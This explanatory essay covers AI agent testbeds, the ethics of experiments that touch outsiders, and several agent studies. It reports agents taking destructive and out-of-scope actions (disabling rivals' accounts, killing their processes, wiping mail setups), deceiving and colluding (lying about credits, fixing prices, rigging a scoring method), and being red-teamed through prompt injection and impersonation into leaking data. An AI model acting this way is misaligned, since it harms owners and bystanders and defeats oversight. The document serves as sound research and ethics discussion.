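# Experimental platforms for AI agents and the duties of those who run them

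## What an agent testbed is and whom it can affect

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. It can delete a file, send a message or buy something, whereas a chatbot only returns text. An agent testbed is an environment for studying how agents behave, alone or among other agents. University groups, AI companies and hobbyists run testbeds. The simplest are simulations with no outside connections, and the most open are public websites that anyone's agent can join.

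*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues of agents with real email accounts in a research laboratory, argues that existing safety tests for agents are often too constrained and hard to relate to real use. This gives researchers a reason to move beyond pure simulation. But agents in a more realistic testbed can also more easily reach the computers and accounts of people who have nothing to do with the research, and take up their time.

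The operator is the person or organization that runs the testbed and is responsible for it. The owner of an agent is the person who sets it up and can change or revoke its permissions. In a laboratory the operator and the owners are usually colleagues, while on a public site the owners may be thousands of strangers. A bystander is anyone whom an experiment affects without their agreement, such as the recipient of an email an agent wrote. Some bystanders never deal with an agent. For example, if an agent leaks its owner's inbox, everyone who has written to that owner loses some privacy.

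An experiment's exposure is the set of real devices, accounts, data and people that its agents can reach, or that others can reach through those agents. The AI company Anthropic, in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Exposure affects the damage. Experimenters often cannot know the likelihood of failure beforehand, because that is what they are trying to measure, but they can decide beforehand what the agents will be able to reach. They may be tempted to allow more over time. By May 2026 Anthropic routinely gave its Claude models enough access to take down an internal company service, a level of access it would have refused outright a year earlier.

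Operators usually limit exposure by running agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. A common form is the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk and operating system that runs on another computer. If an agent wipes the simulated disk, the operator can create a new one, and no one loses personal files.

### How an OpenClaw agent works

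Much of the recent research uses OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under an earlier name, and it became popular in late January 2026. Within days it had millions of installations, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Security researchers adopted it as a test case because its design is typical of agents that run locally, according to *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026).

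The central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. One gateway holds all the agent's messaging connections, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. When the owner sends a request from a phone, the gateway combines it with the agent's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, then passes the text to a language model, which often runs on an AI company's servers. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or open a file. OpenClaw carries out any tool request and gives the model the result. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which the gateway delivers to the phone.

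The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the agent's continuity comes from plain text files in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists them: AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md describes a persona and its limits, MEMORY.md collects long-term facts, and a dated log records each day. The agent can edit these files, including its own instructions. This makes it convenient for an owner to correct the agent's habits by talking to it, but it also means that something a stranger persuades the agent to write down can still affect what it does days later.

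An OpenClaw agent also acts when nobody has written to it. In the versions researchers used in early 2026, a "heartbeat" started the model every 30 minutes by default, with an instruction to read and follow a checklist file, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes. Newer versions treat the heartbeat as an ordinary scheduled job, but setup still creates one that runs every half hour unless the model's provider sets another interval, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. But Shapira and colleagues found the scheduling buggy, and people started most of the actions their agents took.

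The agent's tools include a shell, the text interface through which a user gives a computer commands. Shapira and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer has access by default to all local files, credentials and services. OpenClaw's developers state in *The trust boundary* that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the gateway's machine without asking the owner for approval. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), an outside analysis, also found that commands outside a sandbox have full access to the machine's files and running programs. The workspace folder does not confine the agent, since it is only where the agent starts looking. If the owner pairs a phone with the gateway, the phone can also give the agent access to its camera, screen recordings and location.

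Other defaults do protect the owner. The gateway normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and a stranger who messages the agent receives a pairing code that the owner must approve before the agent will respond. These settings limit who can give the agent orders, but do much less to limit what it can do once it has one. In the developers' experience, most trouble starts at that point, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

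A stranger can manipulate an agent without messaging it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they had come from its owner. For example, a web page might tell any AI that reads it to find the passwords on the computer and send them to a certain address. The attack works because the model receives the owner's request and the web page as a single text, and it does not reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from the rest. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry such instructions, even when only the owner can message the agent. Telling the model to ignore suspicious instructions does not solve the problem, so firm limits have to come from outside the model, through sandboxing or restrictions on its tools.

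The project's developers close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a sandbox, a login or a policy setting. That is a defensible way to sort bug reports, since no developer can promise a model that nobody can fool. But it leaves the owner to limit the damage, and the owner may be a hobbyist with little time.

### Four levels of exposure

Testbeds can be sorted into four levels by how much of the outside world their agents can reach: closed simulations, isolated laboratories with real tools, agents that researchers run on the live internet, and open platforms that strangers' machines can join. These levels are for comparison and are not an established standard, and some projects fall between two of them.

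In a closed simulation, agents act on software that imitates the world, such as an invented town, a shop that makes no real sales, or an inbox where every correspondent is another program. A cyber range, a simulated network on which researchers measure an agent's hacking ability, counts as closed if it has no route to the internet. As long as the simulation stays closed, only the operator can lose anything, mostly money and time. For example, agents can keep talking to each other long after the conversation has stopped being useful, while the operator pays for every word. Shapira and colleagues provoked such an exchange between two of their agents, and it lasted at least nine days. It happened in a laboratory with real tools, but it did not need an outside connection. The agents used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), roughly the length of a short novel,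 so the bill was small. The bigger danger is that the simulation is not in fact closed. In 2026, several tests reached real systems that their operators had not meant to involve.

An isolated laboratory gives agents real tools on machines that hold nothing of value. The agents' commands run and their emails arrive, but the people who deal with the agents have agreed to do so. Those people can still lose things. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, a researcher pressed someone else's agent to delete an email. The agent wiped its entire local mail setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand.

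That laboratory also shows that agents in a sandbox can still affect people outside it. Shapira and colleagues kept each agent on its own virtual machine in the cloud, away from personal computers, where its owner could limit its access to selected services. Yet the agents also had email accounts and access to Moltbook, a public discussion site for AI agents, and one of them posted a document there that named six of the lab's researchers without their consent. The agent had permission to post to the site, so the virtual machine had not failed. OpenClaw's own sandbox has a similar limit. It isolates the commands an agent runs, but the gateway and its messaging connections stay outside. OpenClaw's developers say the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", but that it materially limits the files and programs an agent can reach. The study therefore belongs partly among the isolated laboratories,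 because its agents ran on separate virtual machines, and partly one level up, because they posted publicly.

When researchers run agents on the live internet, their experiments involve bystanders. The operator can switch off every agent, but the inboxes, forums and online shops that the agents contact belong to people who have never heard of the study. For example, an agent asked to find support for a charity might look up addresses and email several hundred people. Some of them might take a few minutes to read the message, wonder whether it is genuine and write a polite reply. The operator may never find out how many did, and people who ignore the email have no obvious way to object to having received it. Agents can also disrupt websites, for instance by repeatedly filling in a small organisation's contact form after misreading an error message.

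Exposure can also grow during an experiment. *Agents Unleashed* reports one OpenClaw user's claim that his agent registered a phone number on its own, connected it to a voice service and called him in the morning. Even if the agent had more help than he remembered, an operator who lists an agent's accounts on the first day cannot assume that the list will still be complete a week later.

The operator of an open platform provides a place for agents to interact, but the agents belong to strangers, who run them on their own machines with their own credentials. The best-known case is Moltbook, which had 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. Bystanders and outside websites are at risk, as they are when researchers run the agents, but so are the agents' owners and everyone whose data is on an owner's computer. Moltbook exposed millions of API keys, the secret codes that let a program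 use someone's account with an online service, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Anyone who finds such a key may be able to run up charges or read data in the owner's name.

Prompt injection is a particular worry on such a site. Each OpenClaw gateway supports one owner or one team whose members trust each other, but a public forum consists largely of text from people the owner has no reason to trust. A malicious post could reach an agent during a scheduled check, when the owner is asleep and the agent has free access to the computer. Many owners saw the danger and put their agents on separate machines, and Mac Mini computers sold out for a while. This reduces exposure, but a separate machine still holds the passwords the agent needs for its work. The operator of an open platform usually cannot tell which owners have taken this precaution, and cannot recall the agents. Closing the site stops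 new posts from reaching them but does not remove anything they have already copied into their memory files.

Before each increase in exposure, researchers should therefore ask what they can learn that they could not have learned at the level below, and who could be harmed. *Agents of Chaos* shows that the answer can differ within a single project. The researchers needed only a working mail setup and a persistent person, both available in the laboratory, to find that an agent would wipe its mail setup under pressure from a stranger. They could probably have used a private copy of a discussion site, instead of the real one, to find that an agent would publish colleagues' names. But a copy could not have shown them what happened after the agent posted its account of the mail incident on the real site, where an agent from outside the lab put it on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.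 Whether that observation justified the exposure is debatable.

The more a testbed is exposed to outsiders, the harder it is to weigh its burdens, because more of them fall on people who don't get the results. In a closed simulation, the operator pays the bill and gets the results. On an open platform, the operator may collect remarkable data while an agent's owner in another country has an access key stolen.

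## The ethical rules inherited from earlier research on networks and people

Most ethical rules for computer research descend from those of medical research, where researchers had to decide who may bear the burdens of an experiment. In 1979 a US national commission set out three principles in *The Belmont Report*, which the Department of Health and Human Services still publishes. The commission had past abuses in mind, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available.

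The principle of respect for persons requires experimenters to let people decide whether to take part. People must have enough information, understand it, and be free from pressure. Researchers may withhold information only if the study requires it, not merely to avoid inconvenience. Any undisclosed risks must also be no more than minimal, and there must be an adequate plan for telling participants afterwards where appropriate.

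Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible, and otherwise maximizing benefits and minimizing harms. The experimenter has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, look for alternative procedures, and ask whether the study needs human subjects. Justice concerns who bears the risks and who receives the benefits. The commission pointed to nineteenth-century hospitals, where poor patients on the wards were the research subjects while private patients received most of the improved care.

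Computer researchers found these principles hard to apply, partly because they may never meet the people they put at risk. *The Menlo Report* (2012), by a working group with David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally as lead authors, adapted them to research on computers and networks. The group kept all three principles but extended their protection to more people. It wanted researchers to ask whether their work had "human-harming potential", not only whether it had human subjects. Respect for persons then covers someone whose computer a program disrupts, even if the researcher is interested only in the program. Beneficence requires researchers to list everyone the work might affect, including network owners and their customers, and to plan how to limit any harm that happens despite the precautions. Justice rules out picking targets because they are easy to reach.

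The group also added the principle of respect for law and public interest. It requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply to them, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. The US government has since archived the report, but USENIX, which runs one of the main computer security conferences, still strongly encouraged authors to read it for the 2026 meeting.

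### Four experiments on other people's systems

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spread by itself across the internet. He wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal. He intended the worm to take up little computing time, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy before adding another. But Morris worried that programmers would keep the worm out by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. The worm checked the same machines far more often than he expected. Copies piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities slowed down or crashed.

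The worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers, according to *Computer Security*, a US General Accounting Office report by Hoy, Brewer and colleagues (1989). They found that it did no permanent damage and mostly wasted computing and staff time, but that a few changes to the program could have made it far worse. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

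The worm showed that nobody was in charge of coordinating a response across the internet, and agencies set up emergency response centers afterwards. But Morris had not designed it to find that out, and a commission at Cornell pointed out that the security flaws he exploited were already well known. The commission accused him of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences (Meredith, 1989, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*). It also noted that his peers and mentors had given him no clear guidance on exploring security flaws. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, the court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorization, not that he meant to do damage.

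The anonymous researcher behind the Carna botnet was much more careful. A botnet is a network of devices that someone controls without the owners' permission. The researcher had found that huge numbers of home routers and set-top boxes accepted a default password or none at all, and between March and December 2012 used about 420,000 of them to scan every address on the internet. *Internet Census 2012*, the researcher's own account, lists the precautions. The scanning program ran at the lowest priority, disappeared when the device restarted, ignored the owner's internet traffic and came with a note giving a contact address. The researcher also left out rare types of device, since some of them were industrial controls.

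The census identified about 1.2 million unprotected devices and found 420 million addresses that responded repeatedly to a simple test message. The operator hoped the data would help other researchers and raise awareness, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Internet Census 2012*. Researchers at two German universities later judged the data authentic but found several flaws in the method, according to Slashdot's *Internet Census 2012 Data Examined*.

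Hardly anyone in the field defended how the operator had collected the data. A researcher at the security company Rapid7 told SecurityWeek that the method was "highly illegal in most countries". In *An ethical examination of the Internet Census 2012 dataset*, Dittrich, Karir and Carpenter (2014) acknowledged the efforts to minimize harm but concluded that no academic review board would ever have approved the project. The operator announced that no devices had been harmed, but had no way of checking all 420,000. The project also grew in scope when the operator found a malicious botnet called Aidra on some of the same devices, and Carna began shutting off the remote login that Aidra used to get in. That may well have protected the owners, but a stranger was now deciding how to configure their equipment. Such a scan soon no longer required other people's equipment, because in 2013 researchers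 at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a tool that could scan the whole address space for one type of service in under an hour from a single computer.

Encore, which Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster published in 2015, measured internet censorship without breaking into any computers. Website owners added a small piece of code to their pages. The code made visitors' browsers try to load material from a site that a government might be blocking, and reported whether they succeeded. The researchers collected about 140,000 measurements from some 88,000 internet addresses in 170 countries, and confirmed that several of those countries blocked sites such as YouTube and Twitter. Most visitors did not know their browsers were taking part, and in some countries a record of trying to reach a banned site could attract police attention.

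To reduce the risk to visitors, Burnett and Feamster limited later Encore measurements to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which many ordinary pages already cause browsers to contact. They argued that asking for consent might increase the danger, because a visitor who had agreed could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the requests. This is a reasonable point about evidence, but it depends on the police believing the denial, and visitors who are not asked cannot refuse the risk. The conference that accepted the paper printed a statement at the top that its program committee did not endorse the experimental techniques or the approach to ethics. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, count Encore among the controversies that led security researchers to take more interest in ethics.

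In the last case, the researchers experimented on people's judgment. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send several small patches to maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced security flaws. They planned to warn the maintainers before any flawed patch entered the code. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could slip a vulnerability past volunteer reviewers, an important question because much of the world depends on Linux. But the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid patch, so it is unclear how much the experiment showed.

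The study burdened the maintainers with much more than reading the patches. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more poor patches, a senior maintainer stopped accepting contributions from the university and started to remove earlier ones. Volunteers rechecked more than 400 past contributions and found most of them sound. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper. They could perhaps have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling the individual reviewers, as companies do when they test their own staff with fake phishing emails.

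### A test with six conditions

All four projects addressed a real problem, and the researchers took steps to limit the harm in at least three of them. The principles help explain what went wrong, but they leave a lot of room for balancing, and researchers who badly want to run an experiment are not well placed to do it. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) also note in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* that the pressure on academics to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants can conflict with ethics.

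A stricter approach requires an operator to meet six conditions before exposing outsiders to an experiment. Most of the content comes from the Belmont commission and the Menlo group, though neither drew up this list. The requirement to meet all six is an inference from the four cases. It means that a very valuable result cannot make up for having no way to stop the experiment.

1. The question is worth answering. The Belmont commission described research as an activity with a stated objective that contributes to general knowledge, and it wanted reviewers to check a study's assumptions before weighing its risks. An operator who opens a site to see what happens would have trouble here.

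2. There is no less exposed way to answer it. The commission wanted risks reduced to those the research objective requires. USENIX's 2026 guidelines ask researchers who test live systems to consider other methods, even harder ones, and to scale experiments down. Applying this to the four levels of exposure, so that an operator has to explain why a simulation or an isolated laboratory would not do, is an inference.

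3. The possible harm is in proportion to the knowledge. This is beneficence in both documents. The commission gave special weight to risks that fall on research subjects. Giving bystanders at least as much weight is an inference, but it is hard to see why people who never volunteered should count for less.

4. The people affected have consented, or there is a sound substitute. US rules, as the Menlo group explained them, let a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, the study would otherwise be impracticable, and people learn about it afterwards where appropriate. A network provider can sometimes agree on its customers' behalf. It is an inference that an operator with no board should find an independent person to make this decision instead of granting itself the waiver.

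5. The operator can stop the experiment and repair the damage. The Menlo group recommended written procedures for limiting harm and a list of people to contact. Requiring a tested way to stop everything before the start, one that does not rely on the network the experiment might disrupt, is an inference from the Morris worm.

6. A named person answers for it. The Menlo group asked for accountability, and the Belmont commission mentioned proposals to tell subjects who was responsible for a study. Requiring a publicly named individual is an inference. The note that Carna left on people's routers had a contact address, but an owner with a broken router could not have held anyone responsible.

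The fourth condition will cause the most trouble, because an agent on the live internet can contact people nobody could have identified in advance. The test would also probably have stopped Encore as it was run, at least until the researchers had tried recruiting informed volunteers. The drawback is that this might have meant fewer measurements from the countries where censorship is worst.

The conditions leave room for accidents. The Menlo group discussed a researcher who studies live malicious software behind several layers of protection and still infects somebody else's computer. It wanted boards to weigh that risk against the crashes and infections that people encounter anyway, and warned that trying to avert all risk can discourage useful research. A similar allowance seems fair for an agent that escapes a well-built sandbox, but too generous for one whose operator gave it an email account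 and told it to find people to write to.

### Why agent experiments often miss ethics review

American universities send research on people to an institutional review board (IRB), which can demand changes or refuse approval. Under the federal definition that the Menlo group worked from, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data, through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. Someone studying agents may think their work has no human subjects, because no one enrolls and the data are about the agent. For example, if an agent emails a shopkeeper and she writes back, the researcher may record only how the agent handled her reply.

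That reading is probably too narrow. "Intervention" includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, and the Menlo group thought this could extend to the person's computing devices. Her reply may also contain private information. But the group found that computing researchers often did not know about the review requirement or believed it did not apply to them, so they never approached their review board.

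Researchers who do approach a review board may not get much scrutiny. The boards at Burnett and Feamster's universities declined to review Encore because they did not consider it human-subjects research. Minnesota's board reached the same conclusion about the Linux study, after the patches had gone out. Boards often lack the technical knowledge to recognize a risky network experiment, as the Menlo group warned. A completed review also does not guarantee that outsiders will accept the result, as the University of Zurich found when its researchers secretly tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users.

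Companies and hobbyists usually have no review board. The federal review requirement applies to federally funded research, so it generally does not cover a company spending its own money or a person running an agent at home. AI Village, a public project whose agents have emailed strangers, was not a university study either. *Ethics and Internet Measurements* discusses a case of the same problem from before AI agents. In 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of what more than 600,000 users saw to study the effect on what they wrote. Cornell researchers worked on the study, but the university's board decided that it did not need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

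Conferences have filled part of the gap. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix, normally an analysis of everyone the research or its publication might affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) points out that publication can itself do harm, for instance by giving attackers a method. Authors could not substitute IRB approval for the analysis. Under the USENIX guidelines, the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, and a team acts unethically if it foresees harm, goes ahead anyway and then writes up how others might avoid it. ACM CCS, another large security conference, follows the same policy and describes IRB approval as neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient.

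For 2027, however, USENIX has made the appendix optional, though it strongly encourages authors to include one. Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds. The organizers expect established methods to need little analysis and want to save the effort for new or substantial risks. This is sensible if people can recognize a new risk. Compulsory statements can easily become a formality, especially now that a language model can write one in seconds. But authors who think their agent study has no human subjects may be the most likely to leave the appendix out.

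The rules at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, come closer to describing an agent experiment. Its 2026 handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) covers direct interactions between "a technical system and human participants" and tells authors to use their institution's review process. Where there is no formal process, they can arrange an informal equivalent, such as a review by peers, which a small company or a hobbyist could also do. The handbook does not make clear whether someone who receives an unexpected email from an agent is a "participant".

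Conference reviewers usually see an experiment after it is over. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS (2026) mainly recommend changes to the paper, and the program committee rejects work on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. The prospect of rejection may make academics more careful beforehand, but it won't affect someone who only plans to post the results on a blog.

### The case for openness

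People who favor open testbeds respond to this caution with the good point that agents are already reaching strangers. OpenClaw had spread widely before any review board could have met. On a public site, thousands of owners with different computers, models and habits will run into failures that a small laboratory team would not think to look for. Outsiders can then report these failures in time for them to be fixed before businesses and governments give similar agents more important work. If researchers wait for a perfectly safe experiment, the public will find the same problems later, when they do more harm.

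The older documents support part of this argument. The Belmont commission wanted researchers to formally study radically new medical procedures at an early stage, and it worried about the loss of potential benefits. Even the Cornell commission that condemned Morris did not want scholars to have to isolate their computers from one another, because the free exchange of information had done so much for science.

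But the value of finding out does not settle who may be exposed. Morris's defenders also claimed that he had made people take security seriously. The Cornell commission replied that society does not excuse a burglar because the neighbors buy better locks. An operator can get many people to examine a problem without involving a stranger's inbox, by publishing code and activity logs or by inviting outside testers to attack agents on machines that hold nothing of value. Some of those people will be attackers, and the Menlo group noted that attackers may exploit a newly published flaw faster than others can repair it. Researchers can often study the agents that are already loose without releasing more.

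Some behavior may appear only when many independently owned agents interact. An open platform might then be the way to study it with the least exposure, and its operator could ask the agents' owners for informed consent. But the owners cannot consent for other people whose messages and personal details are on their computers.

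## Controlled experiments in simulated worlds and isolated laboratories

Simulated societies of language models go back to 2023, when Park and colleagues at Stanford University built a small simulated town called Smallville for their paper *Generative Agents*. Each resident recorded its experiences, scored its memories by importance and periodically drew conclusions from them. The residents socialized believably, but the runs covered at most a week of simulated time, every resident used the same model, and the town offered little to do. In 2024 the company Altera ran larger groups of agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took on specialized jobs and spread a religion, though the run lasted only four hours.

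Both were closed simulations. More recent projects have given agents more time, more tools and more reasons to fight with one another.

### A town, a market and a shared server

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes a town of more than 40 locations that runs on New York time. Its agents have over 120 tools, many of which work only in the right place, so an agent that wants to vote has to go to the town hall. Agents die if they run out of energy, and they can vote to remove one another. The researchers, who work at Emergence AI, ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. They gave all the agents the same rules, which banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Within each of four towns, every agent used the same model, and the fifth town had a mixture.

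In the town run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived without a recorded crime and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor. With xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, all the agents died within four days, after a wave of violence and arson. All ten agents running Google's Gemini 3 Flash survived, but they kept committing crimes until the end. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules, never voted and all died. In the mixed town, three of the ten agents survived.

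Akkil and colleagues' most interesting conclusion is that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it, so testing models one at a time is not enough. In the mixed town, the Grok agents broke rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town, while the Claude agents went from no violations to three in 8,168 actions. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence comes from three Grok agents and two Claude agents in one mixed town. The researchers ran each setup several times and saw the same broad pattern, but they report only one run of each in detail and warn against using the results to rank models.

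A simulation lets researchers check whether agents are telling the truth. Claude's crime-free town also had 18 confirmed cases of fraud, more than any other town. Typically, an agent begged its neighbors for credits, saying it had none and would shut down, when the town's ledger showed it had some left. The researchers also learned that their AI classifier flagged too many statements as deceptive. When they checked its 28 flags in the mixed town against the records, they confirmed only 12. On a public site, where nobody has a complete ledger, they would often have had to guess whether an agent was lying.

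The towns had no working law enforcement, which limits what can be learned from them. There was a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect and no crime was punished, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a follow-up study. A company whose agent burned down a building would presumably revoke the agent's access before it could burn another.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market instead. Some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all of them invented. A customer's agent searches for, say, a Mexican restaurant, asks about the menu and the parking, receives an offer and pays. The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

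utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. For example, suppose a customer wants flautas, which cost $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. If her agent buys them for $10 at such a restaurant, she gains $22 − $10 = $12. If the restaurant has no live music, she loses the $10.

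The sum over all customers is the market's consumer welfare. When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results did not help. Going from three results to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones.

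Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, so chance probably doesn't explain the largest differences. But they suspect that the trouble with long lists comes partly from their market's design. A real shopping service might have a similar problem with very different percentages.

Because the market was closed, the researchers could also test deceptive tactics. In one test, a restaurant's description included a fake emergency alert claiming that health officials had shut down a rival because of *E. coli*. Both restaurants were fictional, but the same claim on a real review site could ruin a business.

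*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic's August 2026 report on experiments with its own models, describes more severe conflicts. In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

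The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. In several of these truces, the agents held a performance contest to pick the winning language, and the agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for a scoring method that would seem neutral but probably let it win.

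With 120 repetitions, Anthropic can compare its models much more reliably than Akkil and colleagues can compare their towns. The percentages apply only to an unusual situation, in which someone has given agents incompatible orders without telling them that the orders conflict, but Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen in real use.

In other experiments, agents caused failures without any hostility. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and could not coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a pricing game, three to eight agents each paid the same cost for the goods they sold. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the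 public listings.

Anthropic thinks one cause is that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. In another test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. If so, a real queue may jam more slowly than the one in the experiment.

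### Five requirements that conflict

*Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists five properties a testbed should have. It should be scalable to a realistic number of agents with a suitable variety of tools. It should have high fidelity, capturing how the most advanced agents behave rather than a crude abstraction of them. It should be externally valid, so that researchers can say under which real conditions their conclusions hold. It should be safe enough for researchers to study dangerous group behavior while keeping it contained. And it should be reproducible, so that researchers can compare methods.

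The foundation points out that scale and fidelity conflict, since the best models are expensive to run. It suggests training smaller models to imitate them. Akkil and colleagues instead used each company's cheaper models, because running ten agents for 15 days takes a lot of computing, and they say that the flagship models might have behaved differently. A small imitation might be good enough for studying how rumors spread. It is riskier for studying what an advanced agent does under pressure, because it may be least accurate in situations that were rare in its training data.

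Larger experiments are also harder to repeat. The budget for one long run with many agents could cover many short runs with a few agents. Anthropic's 120 four-hour episodes allow a statistical comparison. A 15-day town can show changes too slow to appear in four hours, but few researchers can afford to run it 120 times.

External validity can conflict with reproducibility and safety. Emergence World gives its agents live news, live weather and some internet access. Its designers describe it as "not a sandbox" and argue that real agents also have to respond to events their operators did not plan. All five towns received the same news, so the comparison was fair, but another team could not repeat the experiment with the same two weeks of news unless somebody had saved it. An agent that reads live web pages can also come across a prompt injection, which does not happen in a closed town unless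 the researchers put it there.

The live connection does not seem to have added much to this study. The votes, fires and deaths do not appear to depend on the day's headlines, and the designers say operators can switch the feeds off. A recorded copy of the news would probably have been enough. A live connection would be easier to justify in a study of how agents react to breaking events.

An experiment's results can also put outsiders at risk, even if the agents never leave the testbed. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 real open-source projects for security flaws, and when they ran on its Mythos Preview model, they found 266. The agents worked on separate virtual machines, but other people use the software, so the operator holds information that could harm its users if it leaked before someone fixed the flaws.

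### Six agents and twenty people trying to break them

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave up scale and reproducibility to get real tools and inventive opponents. They set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, each on its own rented virtual machine. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on Discord, a group chat service. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and were on a second server. The agents had Proton email accounts, which they needed a lot of human help to set up. They could run any command and use any tool, in some cases with administrator rights.

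The researchers also let outsiders message the agents directly, against OpenClaw's security advice, to see what would happen.

The researchers first gave the agents the names of people in the lab and told them to email each person a greeting. They then invited colleagues and other interested researchers to break the agents in any way they could think of. Twenty people took part over two weeks. The resulting report describes eleven main cases and five more in which the attack failed or the experiment went differently than planned.

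Many of the eleven cases involve an agent obeying the wrong person. One researcher complained to Ash that his emails were going missing, said he was running out of time, and got a list of 124 emails, followed by the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but then handed over the whole email, including the number. Another researcher took the Discord name of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in a channel where the two had already talked, but in a new private channel it believed the impostor, wiped its own memory files, and gave the impostor administrative access.

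Agents also wasted resources. Doug and Mira agreed to remember every conversation with a researcher and kept adding to a file without telling their owner. About ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments then disabled the email server. In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other. Shapira and colleagues first reported that this exchange lasted nine days or more, but in their updated report they say the agents ended it themselves after about an hour.

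The other cases had mixed results. Quinn's answers about Hong Kong politics kept breaking off with an "unknown error", which the researchers attribute to the model's provider. After Ash named a researcher in a public post and apologized, the researcher used the apology to extract one concession after another, until Ash promised to leave the server. Ash also spread a false emergency warning. In one case that went well, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers.

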